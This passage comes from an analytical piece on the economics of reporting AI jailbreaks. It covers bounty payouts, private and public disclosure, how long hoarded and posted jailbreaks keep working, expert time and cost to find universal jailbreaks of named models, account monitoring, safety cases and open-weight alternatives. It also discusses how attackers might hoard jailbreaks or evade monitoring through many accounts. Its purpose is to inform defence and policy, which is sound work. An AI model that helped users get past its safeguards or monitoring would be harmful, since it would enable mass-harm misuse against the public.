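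Even an immediate reply from Moonshot would have had limited effect, because people who have downloaded a Kimi model can keep using the jailbreak whatever Moonshot does. Moonshot could still add classifiers to its hosted service and train its next model to resist the technique. Mindgard also believes that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers behind the model and connect to the internet. If that is a weakness in the hosted service, Moonshot can fix it for all the service's users, so that part of the report was the most useful to Moonshot and probably the most urgent.

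### How do these outcomes affect the decision to report?

A finder who wants money has to guess how the developer will grade the jailbreak. Someone who spends 50 hours on a jailbreak would earn $520 an hour at Anthropic's top bounty from 2025, but only $30 an hour at its lowest. If the finder could earn $150 an hour elsewhere, the work is worth doing only with at least about a 29% chance of the top payment, ignoring the smaller payments. A published grading standard would make that chance easier to estimate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals, because a developer that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to grade a jailbreak too low.

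A finder who wants recognition gets little from a confidential bounty, because even a fixed jailbreak stays secret unless the company agrees otherwise. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News mostly criticised the terms. One was very interested in the subject but thought signing the agreement was a lot to ask. Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme suits finders who want recognition better, because they can eventually publish. The two kinds of programme therefore probably attract different people.

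For a finder who mainly wants the jailbreak fixed, the chance that the developer will ignore a private report matters most. In the worked example, if a private report leads to a fix in ten days on average, posting the jailbreak does better only if there is more than about a 10% chance that a secret ring has it. If the finder thinks there is a one in ten chance that the developer will ignore the report, that threshold falls to about 5%. With an even chance, it falls to about 2%, because the ring's expected uses rise from 870 to about 3,770.

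Those thresholds optimistically assume that a developer who ignores emails would still fix a publicly posted jailbreak within about five days. Still, Moonshot did respond to a journalist after ignoring two emails, so publicity can work when a private message doesn't. But without a safe harbour, few finders will feel legally safe enough to attach a publication deadline to a private report.

After Fable 5, anyone who finds a jailbreak also has to consider that reporting it could get the model withdrawn. Amazon's report led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to the model for 19 days, including customers of Amazon's own cloud. A small company or independent researcher who depends on the model might decide to tell nobody about a minor jailbreak. Developers have a strong reason to answer reports quickly and make sure researchers come to them first, because if the government hears about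 a jailbreak from somebody else, their model can be withdrawn before they have time to fix it.

So far, outside pressure has got faster results than private messages. The government's order came within days of Amazon's warning, and Moonshot replied once the BBC was involved. But Amazon and the BBC are hard to ignore, and Barton-Cooper got nothing when he wrote to SpaceXAI as an individual. He and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept a report from anyone, grade it, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and help the finder publish after a set period. It would pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to. This would give an unknown finder's report a deadline that a company couldn't simply ignore, but only if developers agreed to join.

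## What does this mean for people who want to cause mass harm?

People who report a jailbreak usually want money, credit or a fix. Someone planning to kill thousands of people with a model's help wants none of these, so bounties and better reporting channels won't reach them. They won't post their jailbreaks either, and secret jailbreaks last longer than posted ones. A weapons project needs help over many weeks, so a long-lasting jailbreak is much more useful than a short-lived one. The worry is that defenders never see the jailbreaks that matter most.

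This is partly right, but it fits one kind of attacker much better than the others.

### Would they have a jailbreak to hide?

Someone planning mass harm has strong reason to avoid attention, so they probably won't publish a jailbreak. They would also have to get one first, and Anthropic's 2025 challenge showed that few people can beat the best safeguards. Even fewer also want to kill on a large scale, though one such person could be enough to cause mass harm.

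Clymer and colleagues worry about a different route, in which novices use jailbreaks they could never have found themselves. After a model's release, many more people start looking for jailbreaks, and some with no harmful plans share what they find. If most would-be attackers get their jailbreaks this way, posted jailbreaks matter more than secret ones.

None of the weapons developers in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report clearly relied on a hoarded universal jailbreak, but a careful hoarder is the person least likely to appear in such a report.

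### Does the project take weeks?

Clymer and colleagues assume that an attempt at large-scale harm takes at least two weeks. This seems reasonable for biological weapons, because laboratory work is slow and people need help with problems they could not foresee at the start. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises the government body's tests of more than 30 models, supports this. In its studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

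The institute also asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the model group would have. Someone with workable instructions would still be a long way from having a weapon.

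A long project also needs a broad jailbreak. Anthropic notes in its draft grading scheme that when harm requires several steps, a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover all of them. A narrow jailbreak might work for months and still not help the attacker past the first step.

Cyberattacks can be much faster. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a company network in just over five hours without human help. The institute had spent five months building the network, which had no human defenders, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. Breaking into one company isn't mass harm either, but if a model could attack a hospital system or a power grid that quickly, a jailbreak that lasted a day and a half would give an attacker enough time. Posting the jailbreak would be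 more dangerous than hoarding it, because thousands of people would have time to use it.

### The chance of lasting 30 days

If the closure rate is constant, the chance that a jailbreak still works after a given number of days is e^(−rate × days), where e is about 2.718. For the lone hoarder in the earlier example, the rate is 0.0055 a day, so the chance after 30 days is e^(−0.165), or about 85%.

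| Who has the jailbreak | Closure rate | Works after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hoarder | 0.0055 | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| Ring of twenty | 0.015 | 81% | 64% | 26% |
| Everyone, after a public post | 0.705 | under 0.01% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Everyone, at the pace of 2023 | 0.0076 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

The first three rows are based on guesses. The last uses the rough estimate from old versions of GPT-3.5, where posted jailbreaks were slow to stop working. If a developer fixes jailbreaks that slowly, keeping one secret raises its chance of lasting 30 days only from 80% to 85%. Secrecy is therefore a big advantage only if developers fix posted jailbreaks quickly.

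The hoarder's 85% may also be too high, because many jailbreaks stop working on new models. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, there is a one in three chance that a replacement will happen during a 30-day project that starts at a random time.

Someone who relies on posted jailbreaks doesn't need any one of them to last, because they can switch to the next. Suppose somebody posts a new universal jailbreak once a week on average, at random times. If each lasts 1.4 days, at least one will be working about 18% of the time, or five or six days in 30. If each lasts ten days, that rises to about 76%. At Clymer and colleagues' limit of three useful answers a day, a novice would get about 17 answers in a month in the first case and about 68 in the second, out of a possible 90.

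### How long does it take an expert to find one?

The best available measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a model is how long experts at the AI Security Institute take to find a universal jailbreak, though Davies, who leads the testing team, calls it a rough measure.

| Model | Type of harm | Expert time to get a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes, with a technique already public |
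| Later of the two | Biological | Over 7 hours, with a new technique |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, with inside access |

The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase in six months. The 2026 figures are for cyberattacks, so they don't show whether biological safeguards kept improving, but they may still be progress. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said one model took about five hours to break for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. If cyber was among the ten-minute categories, six hours for cyber requests would be a large improvement.

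When the institute tested GPT-5.6, its testers could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they could immediately see which messages it had flagged. OpenAI points out that real attackers can't see any of this. A skilled outsider would probably need longer than the testers did. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but it gives no figure.

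The effort also depends on the developer. Davies put the range across companies' latest models at about 30 minutes to five hours. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the difference in dollars. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. The search failed for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their cost is listed as above $14,200. An attacker who doesn't care which model helps would start with the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. But these figures don't include the skill that went into building the search tool, and a jailbroken model may still answer a forbidden question wrongly.

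The time needed to find a jailbreak matters because an attacker can replace one that stops working. If finding one takes C hours, a project needs about C × (1 + daily closure rate × days) hours of searching. An expert who needs six hours per jailbreak would spend about 7 hours searching during a 30-day project at the lone hoarder's closure rate, and 24 hours if jailbreaks last only ten days. A persistent novice who needs 120 hours (an invented figure) would spend 140 hours in the first case and 480 in the second. The shorter lifespan adds 17 hours for the expert and 340 for the novice.

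A long-lasting jailbreak would most help the people who are least able to find one. People who can find jailbreaks easily gain little from keeping one secret so that it keeps working. But against the strongest safeguards, even experts may need 50 hours to find one or may fail completely, so they would gain much more from secrecy.

### What have bounties and red teams found?

Bounties could show how many outsiders can find a universal jailbreak, but few recent results are available. OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5 asked selected researchers to solve a series of challenges with a single jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a count of successes, and neither does Anthropic for its programme on cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The clearest public result is still from Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

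There is a better record of attacks by red teams, people whom a developer asks to attack its own safeguards. Expert testers got GPT-5.5 itself to give forbidden biological help, but its classifier caught the relevant jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the version it launched blocked every serious jailbreak it had confirmed from these tests. The AI Security Institute's cyber jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied, including long tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

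Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran automated searches for jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the best jailbreak from these searches and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI's fixes. Anyone secretly keeping the same jailbreak would have lost it, even if nobody had published or reported it.

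This kind of search is probably the best way for a developer to close jailbreaks that it will never see in use, but it's far from complete. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, and even after OpenAI had worked on those, the institute still expected to find similar ones.

### A novice who depends on other people's jailbreaks

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. For a novice who copies jailbreaks from the internet, patch speed matters most. In the earlier example, fixing jailbreaks in 1.4 days instead of ten cut the useful answers by three quarters. Public posting also matters, because a novice has nothing to copy if posters withhold the details.

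If Claude refuses to help a novice, they can try Grok, so a quick patch by one company helps only if the alternatives also refuse or are too weak to be useful.

A novice could also buy a jailbreak that a skilled person has kept off public forums. The $30,000 budget is slightly more than Anthropic's top bounty in 2025, so a novice could in principle outbid Anthropic. But the seller would be helping a stranger with something that could get them both investigated by the police, so most sellers would probably prefer the bounty.

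### A skilled person working alone

The worry about secret jailbreaks applies most to people who want to cause mass harm and can find a jailbreak themselves. They have no reason to share it, so a developer watching public forums won't see it and would patch it only by accident.

Account monitoring matters most against people who want to cause mass harm, starting while they search for a jailbreak. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes how Davies's team broke one chatbot by having an algorithm send it thousands of questions. An outsider who did that would leave a long trail of refused requests. If each failed attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the account banned, someone who made 2,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of a ban. They could open another account, but the developer could connect the two.

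Monitoring also shortens the jailbreak's life once the person starts to use it. The earlier example assumed that one use in 10,000 exposes a jailbreak. If one use in 100 did, the lone hoarder's chance of keeping it for 30 days would fall from 85% to 19%. In OpenAI's own difficult tests, its monitoring of GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the risky biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. A good jailbreak would evade it more often than those cases did. Still, a person who asks 150 questions over a month gives the developer many chances to notice a pattern, and OpenAI says it reviews accounts for patterns as well as checking single requests.

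Anthropic's draft scheme scores skill at jailbreaking separately from skill at making weapons. A talented jailbreaker with no biology training might gain a lot from a model's answers. An experienced biologist who can't jailbreak would depend on jailbreaks posted by others, much like a novice, but would make fewer mistakes when using the model's help. The most dangerous lone attacker has both skills, but also needs the model least.

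### A state or a well-funded group

A state can pay experts to look for jailbreaks full-time, and can buy others. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing would cost $1.4 million, a trivial sum for a government. An outside group couldn't simply copy that search, because it would have to send its attempts through accounts that OpenAI watches.

Public posting of jailbreaks makes little difference to a state-backed group, and patch speed makes only a modest one, since the group can keep several jailbreaks in reserve. Account monitoring is the most useful of these defences but also the easiest for a state to get round, by using many identities or stolen accounts. US officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used the Fable 5 jailbreak, though nobody has published evidence for this. Tips from intelligence agencies may be more useful than the developer's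 own logs.

A state may also have less to gain from a jailbreak, because it can employ scientists and hackers and run its own models. But Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5, concluded that the model could assist even highly skilled hackers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, warned that the model's ability to help experts plan was still a critical concern, though SecureBio hadn't systematically tested how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

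### The safety case and the response clock

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. The example by Clymer and colleagues treats a developer's speed of response as part of the argument. It starts with an estimate of yearly risk:

Risk = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success

Safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success by slowing the work, so the attacker is more likely to give up before finishing. Suppose that someone needs answers to 60 questions and can use three answers a day, which takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds ten days, an attacker who gives up after 25 days would finish only with the unguarded model.

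The developer estimates those extra days by paying a red team to get answers to a set of harmful questions, and uses a separate test to estimate how much time account bans would add. The developer then compares the risk with and without the model, and the difference has to stay below a limit.

New jailbreaks could push the risk over the limit after release, so the developer also promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of predicting this. In the simulation described earlier, the risk took three months to reach the limit, which would give the developer two months to notice the rising risk.

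A secret jailbreak doesn't necessarily undermine this argument. The red team keeps searching after release, and it can use the same forums and black markets as attackers. If the red team is better than novices at finding jailbreaks, as the argument requires, its results already account for most jailbreaks a novice might find and keep secret.

The greater difficulty is that the one-month deadline starts only when the developer sees the risk rising. The developer in the example patches jailbreaks that its classifiers flag, that appear on the internet or that someone submits for a bounty, and a good hoarder avoids all three. At the lone hoarder's closure rate, a jailbreak would have a 72% chance of still working after two months, by which time the developer would need to have noticed it.

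But the three-month figure assumes that the safeguards fail for everyone. If only one attacker in ten had the secret jailbreak, the added risk would be about a tenth as large and might never reach the limit. A tenth would be too low if the people with the jailbreak were the most capable attackers rather than typical ones.

The case also covers only novices, so the developer has to show separately that the model doesn't add much risk in other ways, including by helping skilled people. That would be hard to argue for cyberattacks after Irregular's findings on GPT-5.5. Secret jailbreaks therefore matter most for the attackers the example leaves out, and a developer that relied on it would need a second argument for them, probably based on monitoring.

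### Why not use an open-weight model?

Someone with an open-weight model doesn't need a jailbreak that keeps working, because they can remove the model's refusals and no patch or ban can affect their copy. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The disadvantage of open-weight models is that they are weaker than closed ones, though not by much. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint assessment by the institute and its US counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

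Open-weight models trail hosted models by four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days, and the lone hoarder's jailbreak lasts 182 days on average. An attacker who hoards a jailbreak of a hosted model therefore gets a head start of a few months over one who waits for an open-weight model to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model would match its cyber ability between January and April 2027.

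How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters less to a patient attacker than to someone who needs the strongest model now, for example to attack a system before its owner fixes a flaw. The measurements cover only cyber tasks, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. Safeguards on hosted models can lengthen this buffer, and a universal jailbreak shortens it for anyone who has one. Defenders can use the time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

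Developers of open-weight models could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for models that predict and design proteins, and did little damage to their other abilities. But further training on the omitted material may restore the missing knowledge.
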